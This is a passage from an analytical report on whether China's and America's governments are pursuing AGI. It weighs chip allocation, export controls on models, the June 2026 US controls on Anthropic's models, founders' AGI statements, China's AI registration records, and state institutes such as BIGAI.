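This is a much weaker form of centralisation than the one Chan was looking for, because software can't easily turn scattered data centres into one training cluster. Chan also saw no sign in February that the state was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent, and the companies' later orders suggest that they don't expect a takeover. Reuters reported in October, according to AsiaOne, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that American rules allow, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion.

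The state could, however, centralise computing power by deciding who gets new Chinese chips, without seizing any data centres. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is likely to expand its advanced production in Shanghai. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, expects the government to help SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers allocate the new capacity. If officials reserved most of it for one or two frontier labs, Chan's second indicator would point to a race.

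Triolo does not predict such an allocation. Huawei has designed a system that links up to 8,192 of its new processors, and Triolo thinks the first users will probably be Huawei, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and laboratories that need entirely Chinese equipment. Independent labs with a dependable supply of Nvidia chips have less reason to switch. That order of delivery would put self-reliance first, although it would partly reflect the independent labs' own preferences.

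### Will China close its models?

Nusca (2026) points out in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* that until 2026 the two countries' technology restrictions fell mostly on chips and other physical goods. In the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models as well, including unreleased ones. The limits could have covered both open-weight and closed models. Officials had decided nothing and had no timetable, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*.

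Accounts differ over who proposed sorting the models into tiers. The Next Web attributes the idea to a panel of Chinese legal scholars. Under their scheme, developers would file a simple notice for basic tools and undergo a security review for stronger ones, and nobody outside China could use the most sensitive models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington institute that favours tighter controls on chip exports to China, describes a similar division as part of the ministry's proposals. Both accounts rely on Reuters. The difference matters because scholars can propose a scheme that no ministry intends to adopt.

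Later in July the Financial Times reported that officials might stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the best models but still let them use the models online. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) adds that the ministry asked companies about barring overseas manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. This would protect the designs but could deprive Chinese companies of chips they badly need, so a government in a hurry to reach AGI would be unlikely to consider it.

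In the same month, the heads of Chinese labs told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to close their models, and Xi promoted openness in his speech at the Shanghai conference. Graylin and colleagues offer three explanations for the contradiction: the labs might not have known about the plans, officials might have disagreed, or the restrictions might have been much narrower than a general move to closed models.

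October's draft rules support the third explanation. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export China restricts or bans. The proposal would not affect foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software use a model on its developer's servers. It also exempts technology that is already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

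Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes what the ministries wanted to ban. This includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. The ban would therefore depend on a model's training data or an agent's users, rather than on how capable either is. On this description, a model that matched people at most tasks could fall outside the ban if it had been trained only on ordinary text.

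A government guarding its progress towards AGI would more likely have based the export ban on models' capabilities. However, an industry researcher told Global Times that exports of "core" large models would be prohibited and exports of "important" ones restricted. If the final rules define "core" models by their capabilities, the catalogue will be stronger evidence that the government is pursuing AGI.

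| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Registration of certain technology transfers abroad | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Export limits on 23 AI technologies | Published as a draft; consultation closed on 15 November |
| Blocking foreign downloads of the best models | Under discussion in July; the October draft is narrower |
| Barring foreign factories from making Chinese-designed AI chips | Under discussion in July; the October draft would restrict exports of some chip-design technology |
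| Restrictions on outbound investment | Regulations introduced in June |
| New limits on who can fund AI companies | Under discussion in July |

Developers kept publishing models after the registration rule took effect. On 22 October, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had completed registration. They could then release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still the leading open-weight model a month later.

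Beijing has therefore gained more oversight of open releases without ending them. Kristy Loke, who also contributed to the report from Shanghai, had argued in July that Chinese regulators would probably add tests, risk tiers and narrow prohibitions instead of banning open models. Loke sees Beijing's emphasis on openness as rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months will be decisive. Kimi's release fits that view, but it would also suit a government that wanted AGI and thought open models were helping its labs catch up.

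### Investors and researchers

The state has also tried to keep AI companies and their staff from leaving China. In June it introduced regulations restricting outbound investment. At the time, according to FDD, authorities were investigating whether Manus, an AI start-up with ties to the American company Meta, had broken export control law in trying to leave the country.

The evidence on controls over foreign investment is less clear. Beijing had begun to restrict American investment in leading AI companies before DeepSeek's second funding round, and in July officials discussed limiting who could fund AI companies and tightening oversight of foreign acquisitions. The Next Web wrote at the time that China was already "steering who can back its startups", but it cited no rule requiring American investors to seek approval, and the accounts from FDD, TechRepublic and Nusca don't describe one.

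The evidence on travel is even thinner. The Next Web says that China has been "grounding its AI researchers", but doesn't explain how many people this affects or who gives the orders. It could mean anything from a formal ban on travel by all senior AI researchers to a manager's advice to avoid American conferences.

Beijing would lose little by keeping out American investors if Chinese investors could replace them, and the strong demand for DeepSeek's shares in October suggests that they could. Keeping researchers at home makes it harder for foreign companies to recruit them, but it also cuts the researchers off from colleagues abroad. Under Explanation A officials would want to keep the people who might build AGI, and under B the people who build successful AI companies, so these measures hardly help to choose between the two.

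Beijing's controls over companies count against the idea that it simply reacts to them, since the companies often want something else. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups, but firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers may distrust a partly state-owned supplier. Beijing is also reluctant to let leading firms list on foreign stock exchanges. In terms of the five levels of involvement, the state is directing parts of their business, including where they may raise money and expand, without directing them to build AGI.

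### What Washington sells and withholds

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022. Some Biden officials wanted an American lead in AGI, so the controls are partial evidence that AGI influenced policy. But the controls could only slow China down, unless American labs got the chips that companies such as Alibaba could not buy and used them to build more capable models.

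Trump's decisions on the H200 are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. By May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. If each received the same allowance as ByteDance and Tencent, they could buy up to a million chips in total. Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The government also stood to collect a 25 per cent tariff, because the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

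If the president believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world, he probably would not offer his country's main rival a million chips suitable for training frontier models. The sales fit much better with David Sacks's goal of a world that runs on American technology. They would earn money for Nvidia, keep Chinese developers dependent on its software and take customers from Huawei. Beijing seems to have feared that its own chipmakers would lose customers, which would explain why it refused so many of the chips Washington was willing to sell.

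The administration still restricted exports of America's best chips, the Blackwell line, to China, and it tightened its chip limits again in November. Selling an older chip while withholding a newer one is a sensible way to make money and stay ahead. Washington would have a reason to do that whether or not the most capable AI of 2030 turned out to be AGI.

### The June controls on Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers to submit new models for voluntary testing before release. Anthropic then released Fable, which it presented as a safer version of its Mythos model, without submitting it for testing. In response, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. According to FDD, the controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

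The department cancelled the controls after about three weeks of talks with the company. FDD gives no exact dates, but it had reported the end of the controls by 9 July, so the department must have imposed them by about 18 June. During those weeks, Washington restricted access to a frontier model more tightly than Beijing's October draft would, since the draft would let foreigners keep online access.

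Either government might have taken such steps because it wanted AGI, feared cyberattacks, wanted to protect trade secrets or sought bargaining leverage. Its motive would affect what it restricted and when it eased the restrictions.

| Explanation | What we would expect | China's October draft | American controls in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of cyberattack | Limits based on what a model can do for hackers | Partial fit: covers some hacking technology, but online access stays open | Partial fit: the models could find software flaws, but American users kept access |
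| Trade secrets | Limits on weights, data and designs, while customers can still use the models | Good fit, apart from the concessions to open source | Poor fit: foreign customers lost access, then regained it within weeks |
| Bargaining | Limits that end in return for a concession | Possible, but nobody has reported an offer | Good fit, if the bargaining was with Anthropic |
| AGI goal | Limits based on general capability that spare the lab's own research | Poor fit | Poor fit: the lab's foreign staff lost access |

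The Chinese commerce ministry said the draft was partly meant to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. The exemption for online access is consistent with this aim, because a developer can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers and block those who misuse it, but cannot do so once they have downloaded the weights. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had recently alarmed Chinese officials, and Z.ai had since released a product with similar abilities.

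Protecting trade secrets explains more of the Chinese proposals, including the limits on chip designs and the tougher penalties that officials discussed in July for people who leak or steal AI technology. FDD reports that the ministry also wanted stricter punishment for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. A rival can distil a model through an API, so the ministry would need such penalties if it left online access open. But the draft would make it fairly easy for companies to publish their weights, which reveals much of what a thief would want, so Beijing seems to want to decide which secrets its companies give away.

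China may also want the controls for bargaining with the United States. The timing is weak evidence of this. The draft appeared about three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington and a month before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, but with three meetings between the two presidents in 2026, almost any announcement that year would have been close to one. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, but it would probably have said that either way. Better evidence would be an offer to drop some of the controls in return for Blackwell chips or the removal of Chinese companies from American blacklists.

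Washington's dispute with Anthropic looks more like bargaining. The company skipped a voluntary test, the government imposed a severe restriction, and the two sides negotiated until the government lifted it. The government then tried to make early testing part of its discussions with OpenAI. Fear of cyberattack alone could still explain both the restriction and its removal three weeks later, if Anthropic gave the government a reason during the talks to think the models less dangerous, for example by adding safeguards.

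The June controls are the hardest to explain as part of a government effort to reach AGI. They shut Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's best models, which risked slowing research at one of the labs most likely to build AGI. The government could easily have exempted those employees. But the controls lasted only three weeks, and a government pursuing AGI might accept such a short delay to establish that labs must let it test their models. If the government had kept foreigners out permanently while giving Anthropic's own researchers full access and more computing power, that would have been much stronger evidence that it wanted AGI for itself.

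## What companies say and do

The leaders of at least five major Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. People who think Beijing also wants AGI often quote them, as ChinaTalk's Believer did. But a founder's ambition is evidence about the government only if officials inspired it or later adopted it. The order in which companies and officials acted gives some idea of whether either happened.

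### Five company leaders on AGI

According to Chan, Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot AI because he wanted to make a "moonshot" attempt at AGI. In ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, an English version of an interview from February 2024, Yang describes the company as combining OpenAI's "technology idealism" with the "business philosophy" of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also said in 2024 that his goal was AGI.

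Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told analysts on 20 February 2025 that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", Fortune (2025) reported. The remarks from that call in Alibaba's *Scale Up AI Investments in Three Areas Over the Next Three Years* (2025) cover cloud computing, AI models and online shopping, and don't include the term. Seven months later Wu gave a whole speech on AGI, which Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* reproduces in full. He defined AGI as a system with "general human-level cognition", said that it now seemed inevitable, and described a later stage, superintelligence that would improve itself. He described the same stages at a conference in Wuzhen that November, according to Zhang (2025).

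Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, said on a podcast that he and his colleagues founded the company "to explore what AGI ultimately is" (Chan's translation), not just to make money. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reports that he expected AI to surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 but to fall far short in many others.

Yan Junjie of MiniMax also explained his route to AGI in a podcast interview. It relies on models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Chan summarises the interview without quoting it, so it is unclear what Yan means by AGI.

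### Four hours with DeepSeek's investors

Liang made the fullest statement in May 2026, when he talked to investors for three hours and 44 minutes. He did not intend to publish his remarks, but a transcript spread on Chinese social media in late July.

DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, according to Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, but it probably is. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, by the Chinese reporters 李 and 温 (2026), reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it. In June, before the leak, the South China Morning Post reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors at an online meeting that he was committed to AGI. A few days after the transcript spread, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its next funding round, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said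 to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of AGI. He compared progress to a staircase, where the step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers. The step for 2026 was agents, and the next would be continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends. He thought such a model could do everything people can do, including designing its own successor, and that robots would come after that.

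He called products for consumers and businesses by-products of this work, and said that a full shift to commercial work was still a long way off. A Chinese outlet that collected 52 of his remarks quotes him as saying that DeepSeek builds models first for its own researchers because that is the fastest way to AGI.

Liang blamed the gap with the United States entirely on computing power. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind, with a twentieth of the compute. He said the company could not train a model as large as the biggest ones even if it spent 50 billion yuan, about as much as it was then raising. Training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At October prices in China for servers with similar chips, those would cost nearly 120 billion yuan, twice the capital of the national AI fund.

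If Liang is right, a government that shared his goal would know to give him chips, but he described getting a modest number. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allocated 16,000 of its new processors to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed them more, since DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He also told the investors that the government would not give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk sensibly takes this as reassurance about his financial discipline rather than as a literal forecast.

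### Belief, business and borrowed language

A founder can believe in AGI and also profit from talking about it. Liang's conduct is evidence that he believes in it. He put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek in June 2026, and he neglected its chatbot when it was one of the best known in the world. The investment also kept him in control of the company, which gave him a second reason to make it, but he could have kept control while pursuing a more profitable plan.

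The goal of AGI also helps with hiring, so a lab that cannot match American salaries or computing power has an obvious reason to promote it to researchers. Liang said that none of DeepSeek's first few dozen employees had thought about getting rich or taking the company public, and that people who had would not have joined. He told investors that he was sure to achieve AGI as long as his team stayed together.

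Wu's statements are harder to separate from his business. Alibaba rents out computing power, and in his speech he predicted that AI would need enormous amounts of it. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's founder, thought Wu sounded sincere but attributed his new language mainly to investors' enthusiasm for Alibaba's growing cloud business and its plan to spend about $50 billion over three years.

Some of the language Chinese companies use about AGI comes from California. Zhipu's chief operating officer said in 2025 that the company followed OpenAI's five levels of AGI, which start with simple conversation (TechNode, 2025). Afra, who writes about Chinese and American technology culture, describes a "faith gap" in China, where people in the industry constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. She heard much the same from founders and researchers during five weeks there in 2025. They watched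 Silicon Valley closely and were ready to chase its next breakthrough.

Politics affects how openly founders talk. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators, who then halted the stock market listing of his company Ant. Afra writes that large companies then stopped offering grand visions and began again only after DeepSeek's success. A lack of AGI talk in 2022 might therefore reflect fear, and plentiful AGI talk in 2026 shows at least that officials tolerate it. State-owned media even reported Liang's leaked remarks, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

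None of these motives requires an order from Beijing. The founders' vocabulary seems to owe more to OpenAI than to any ministry.

### Who moved first?

If the state had set AGI as a goal and companies had followed, official decisions should usually have come first. Since 2022, they do not appear to have.

| Date | Companies | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
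| March 2023 | Baidu opens its chatbot to invited users | |
| April 2023 | | Regulators draft strict rules for generative AI; the Politburo promotes general AI |
| July–August 2023 | Liang founds DeepSeek; Alibaba releases its first Qwen model | Regulators issue softer final rules |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| February 2025 | Alibaba calls AGI its main goal | Xi meets entrepreneurs, including Liang |
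| April 2025 | | Xi leads a Politburo session on AI |
| August 2025 | | The State Council issues the AI+ opinions |
| September 2025 | Wu gives his speech on superintelligence | |
| March 2026 | | The Five-Year Plan includes "exploring" paths to general AI |

ChatGPT, an American product, prompted the first round of responses in both columns. Baidu and the Politburo each reacted within five months, so it hardly matters that Baidu moved a few weeks earlier. The Politburo acted before DeepSeek existed, but it didn't necessarily inspire Liang, whose hedge fund already had the money and the chips.

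The choice of starting point also affects who appears to lead. In a table that began in 2017, the State Council's AI plan would come first. Zhipu was spun off from Tsinghua University, a public institution, in 2019, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. Beijing's state-backed AGI institute opened in 2020, still before ChatGPT.

The period after R1 is a better test, because one company succeeded first and officials clearly responded. Singer and Sheehan write in their Carnegie Endowment paper that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised by their developers' success". The leaders then invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings and encouraged local governments to use the technology. The state broadcaster briefly showed Liang at Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, but the official account did not quote him, according to The Star's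 *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025).

The word "seemingly" is important because Singer and Sheehan infer the surprise from what leaders did afterwards, and officials might have celebrated an expected success in much the same way. But if the surprise was real, it is strong evidence against the idea that the state had directed DeepSeek, because officials who choose a lab's research and allocate its chips should know roughly how it is doing. It is weaker evidence against an AGI goal, because a government that hoped one of its many labs would succeed could still be surprised by which one did.

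Officials also tightened their hold on DeepSeek, although the state had not ordered its research. Zhejiang Province, where the company is based, reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet its managers, and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Singer and Sheehan also mention that leading AI researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States. They see these controls as part of an older pattern, in which the Party loosens its grip when China seems to be behind in technology and tightens it when it feels strong.

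The order of events can still be misleading. The leadership had announced the AI+ initiative at an economic conference in 2024, before R1 came out, although the AI+ opinions followed R1 by seven months and look like a reaction to it. R1 may have made officials more ambitious about spreading AI, but they already had the idea. The Five-Year Plan's line on general AI came more than a year after R1, which was long enough for companies, scientists or state planners to have suggested it. Without the drafting papers, outsiders can't tell which of them did.

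### What 6,000 registrations show

China's compulsory registration records show who is behind each AI service offered to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025. They fall into two sets, one covering generative AI models and the services built on them, and the other covering the specific algorithms that companies use to produce text, images, sound and video.

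Most of the 6,000 records probably belong to the second set. By the end of 2025 regulators had accepted 748 generative AI services and registered 435 applications that use them, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). MLex dates the first total from April 2024, but it equals the sum of the annual figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 (64, 238 and 446), so it evidently covers all three years. Because one company can register many algorithms, the 6,000 records represent far fewer models.

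Qian found that private companies had led both the development and deployment of models since 2023, while state bodies had become more active but remained secondary. Among state-owned companies, Inspur had seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. Public hospitals had registered five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had registered seven customer-service assistants. Some public laboratories were building general-purpose models, but more were building specialised ones, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers.

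This evidence is convincing for products that the public can use. It fits Explanation C, that companies lead and the state reacts. It also fits Explanation B, because a government that wanted broad AI strength might let companies provide it. But the register leaves out research that companies keep to themselves, military systems, and services sold abroad, and it would not include a secret state project to build AGI.

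The register also doesn't show how large or important a model is, who paid for it, or who decided to build it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, so together they count no more than CivilGPT. State investors put 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek in October 2026, but its entry doesn't reflect that.

Local subsidies distort the numbers further. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its top reward for registering a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities pay at least 500,000 yuan. Five provinces account for more than 80 per cent of all development and deployment. Qian warns that some entries may only be a response to the subsidies. The data may also contain errors, because Qian built partly on an earlier study, Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, whose analyst looked up some details in state databases in batches and checked only a sample.

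Qian's second conclusion, that most leading developers care more about commercial uses than about frontier capability, is less certain. Alibaba's registrations cover shopping, food delivery and office software, yet its chief executive calls AGI the company's main goal. Both can be true, because a company might register fifty small applications and still use most of its computing power for one large model.

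### Following fast

Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, companies that reproduce a leader's advance soon after it has been shown to work. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued at a conference in Beijing that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once somebody has proved it, as they did with electric cars. American labs had also taken Liang's first two steps, chain of thought and agents.

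The gap between American and Chinese models can be short. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) judged roughly comparable to Anthropic's Fable, released about a month earlier. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces), and Fable cost $50. Moonshot could hardly have planned and trained K3 in a month, so it must have started before Fable's release, using methods that were already known. Distillation, which Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of using on a large scale, may explain some of the catching up. Chan, writing for Brookings, thinks it is only part of the explanation, because the labs also publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

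Publishing model weights also started at least partly as imitation. Meta's Llama models were the standard for open models before Alibaba's Qwen overtook them. The Chinese government now promotes openness, but the State Council had already listed open source among the principles of its 2017 AI plan, so it is hard to say whether companies or officials led. Liang gave the investors commercial reasons for publishing weights. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and he said that rivals running the same model could not profitably charge less. He also thought such restraint made AGI more likely, and that Zhipu's openness seemed forced.

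The order is less clear for self-improving AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) presents Chinese developers as trying to close a gap with Anthropic, which announced in June 2026 that it was getting closer to AI that can improve itself. But in March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, had told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year. Wu had described self-improving AI six months before Luo spoke.

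If Chinese officials believe that their companies can match any American breakthrough within months, they don't need a crash programme, even if they want AGI. This strategy of fast following would also suit officials who only want useful AI. China's lack of haste is therefore weaker evidence against a long-term AGI goal than it would be in a country whose labs had nobody to follow.

### Do the companies mean it?

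Chorzempa called himself "an outlier" for believing that Chinese companies are serious about AGI. He cited DeepSeek's and Moonshot's stated goals, as well as earnings calls in which other labs talk about getting AI to improve itself. He also said these labs expect to build on American work on alignment and security instead of solving those problems themselves. Consistent with this, ChinaTalk noticed that nobody raised the dangers of AGI during Liang's meeting, which lasted almost four hours.

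Chan takes the opposite view in the Brookings essay. He writes that Chinese companies discuss AGI less as a turning point in human history, with Liang and Wu among the exceptions, and compete instead on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as cars and robots. He attributes this to the chip shortage and Beijing's policies. Yet in his newsletter in February 2026, he wrote that many of China's top AI leaders talk openly about pursuing AGI, "and quite frequently", and gave five examples. Both statements can be true if the leaders other than Liang and Wu talk about AGI without expecting it to transform the world, but his examples suggest there are more exceptions than the essay names.

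Work on efficiency is also weak evidence that a company has given up on AGI. Liang said that more efficient computation lets DeepSeek train larger models with the chips it has. Moonshot has used more compact number formats in training, which saves memory. Both a lab pursuing AGI with too few chips and a lab trying to sell cheap chatbots would take steps like these.

Zilan Qian, whom Thompson also quotes, writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through contact with the physical world, while Americans imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Liang is closer to the Americans, since he expects AI to improve itself first and then solve robotics. Wu wants both self-improvement and direct access to data from the physical world. Company leaders can therefore be serious about AGI and still disagree about how to reach it with the scientists who advise the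 government.

### American companies and the race

In the United States, AGI was a company goal long before it appeared in federal law. In 2017, Sam Altman asked intelligence officials for billions of dollars to pursue it, but Congress didn't write the term into law until December 2025. Schneider told Thompson that science fiction about life after AGI had deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. Sheehan said Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, while China's political leaders judge new evidence without that story in mind.

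Companies also made the argument about China to the government. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI warned in its submission of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle, as Abiri reports. OpenAI's date matches that of the innovation target in China's 2017 plan, which did not concern AGI.

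Four months later the Action Plan opened by describing a race for global dominance. The administration had adopted this theme before it received the companies' submissions. Trump signed an order on American leadership in AI in January 2025, and in February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Abiri argues that the race story serves both companies, which want fewer rules, and politicians, who want a simple story.

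The government did not take up Altman's early request for billions. Companies had much more success when they asked for lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres. Both cost the Treasury less, and the administration could grant them without deciding whether it wanted AGI.

### Can companies give a state its goal?

If companies persuaded a government to adopt AGI as a goal, the government would still have that goal. Explanation C would then have turned into A, in which the state itself pursues AGI. For this to happen, officials would have to go beyond helping the companies and make sacrifices of their own for AGI.

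Chinese companies can change policy. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed that AI developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were milder, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper. The companies gained more freedom to work at a time when the government was worried about falling behind, but they did not get it to adopt their aims. The numerical targets that the State Council set two years later were for the use of AI.

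The American case became easier to judge in 2026, when a leading lab asked for something the White House did not want. In June, Anthropic called for "the option" of a temporary global pause in AI development, because people might lose control of systems that improve themselves. Chow notes that critics dismissed such warnings as marketing. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, went further in September and called for the whole industry to slow down, but Trump refused.

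Anthropic is only one company, and others have different interests. Nvidia wants to sell China the chips that Amodei wants to withhold. Anthropic also had something to gain, since a pause would preserve its position near the front and chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors. Still, when Anthropic asked for a slowdown, Trump chose to keep going and gave the American lead as his reason. Staying ahead of China therefore seems to be his own aim, even if someone else suggested it first.

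If only American labs paused, and Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months was right, Chinese companies would catch up in that time and then no longer have anyone to follow. Beijing would have to decide whether to fund research that no American lab had done first.

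## State laboratories, research papers and the possibility of a secret programme

The Chinese state already funds some AGI research that does not follow the leading American labs. The best-known recipient is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). BIGAI exists because officials agreed to support an institute whose goal was AGI, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba chose that goal themselves. This makes BIGAI the strongest visible evidence that part of the Chinese state wants AGI.

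### An institute for AGI

Zhu Songchun, a specialist in computer vision, founded BIGAI in 2020 after 28 years in the United States, most recently at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to the institute's 2026 brochure, it is a non-profit supported by Beijing's city government and the national ministries of science and education. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese AI lab that openly has AGI as its sole mission. The institute had room for 1,000 staff and had recruited about 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities.

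*Tongyong rengong zhineng* clearly means artificial general intelligence here. The brochure gives "Artificial General Intelligence" as the international name for the field, and in BIGAI's logo, the letters A, G and I form most of the character *tong* (通).

Zhu does not expect large language models to become AGI. In July 2026 he told a forum in Shanghai that equating the two was a mistake, and he criticised the belief that ever more data and computing power will produce intelligence (肖, 2026, *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*). BIGAI's alternative is "small data, big tasks". Its researchers give a simulated agent its own needs and values, and want it to set itself tasks and learn from few examples, as a child does. The institute says its prototype, a simulated girl called Tong Tong, has reached the level of a five- or six-year-old, but BIGAI also designed the test.

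The brochure lists a computing platform among the institute's facilities but gives neither its capacity nor the institute's budget. As a rough illustration, if BIGAI filled all 1,000 places and spent a million yuan a year on each, it would spend a billion yuan a year. According to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, Alibaba planned to spend more than 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. At that rate, Alibaba would spend a billion yuan in about three days, while the four biggest American spenders would spend the equivalent in about two hours.

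Companies that BIGAI presents as part of its network have raised about 1.2 billion yuan in total, less than 1 per cent of what DeepSeek raised in 2026. The state could afford a much larger institute, since its science and technology budget for 2025 was 1.24 trillion yuan.

Zhu has asked for more, telling high-level state bodies that his project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", according to CSET. The phrase refers to the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite between the 1950s and 1970s. But Zhu was a scientist promoting his own field, much as Sam Altman was promoting his when he told American officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Xi has invoked "two bombs, one satellite" in general terms, ChinaTalk notes, but has not turned the idea into a concerted push for AGI. In January 2025 Zhu was still urging China to explore several paths to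 general AI at once (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*).

China chose to launch regional AI labs funded by rich cities instead of a few national labs, according to The Diplomat (2023). Beijing's city government therefore has a clear AGI goal, though it is hedging by promoting "diversified technology roadmaps", as described in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation article reports that other state bodies have since founded AGI centres, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute in 2024.

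The national government is also involved. The science ministry approved a national key laboratory for AGI, which BIGAI runs with Peking University. AGI is therefore one of the ministry's own policy goals, which supports Johnson's view. But Explanation A, that the state itself is pursuing AGI, requires leaders to give up other things they value for it, and they give up very little to support an institute of this size. BIGAI also has to produce useful technology while it works towards AGI. Its AI agents are used in more than 20 industries, and six aluminium companies use them to detect leaks of molten metal by sound.

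### What 850 papers show

For CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), William Hannas and three colleagues looked for evidence of AGI in scientific papers. They listed abilities that AI still lacked, such as common sense, memory of past events and learning from a few examples, and sorted them into 12 categories. They searched databases for papers on these subjects in Chinese and English, had experts assess the results, and then looked for more work by the same authors and institutes. After removing thousands of papers on routine uses such as self-driving cars, they had 850 by China-based scientists, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

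A paper did not have to mention AGI to be included. The categories covered subjects such as robot navigation, emotion recognition and chips modelled on neurons. Only 61 papers discussed AGI without addressing a specific problem of this kind. Hannas and his colleagues counted the others because they judged the work to be a step towards AGI, whether or not its authors intended it as one.

The study shows convincingly that many Chinese scientists were working on problems that an AGI might have to solve. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and BIGAI contributed 39 of them. But CSET relied on expert opinion to select the papers, and it warns that outsiders cannot reproduce the selection. The researchers also favoured government-funded papers when deciding whose other work to look for. The collection therefore can't be used to estimate how much of this research the state funds.

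CSET attributes 70 per cent of the collection to Beijing's five leading institutions, but their true share is probably well below that. CSET added up the five institutions' papers to get 587, so a paper with authors from two of them was counted twice. According to the study, 370 Chinese institutions had an average of 3.9 papers each, or about 1,440 in all, which means the average paper was counted 1.7 times. Beijing is still clearly the main centre.

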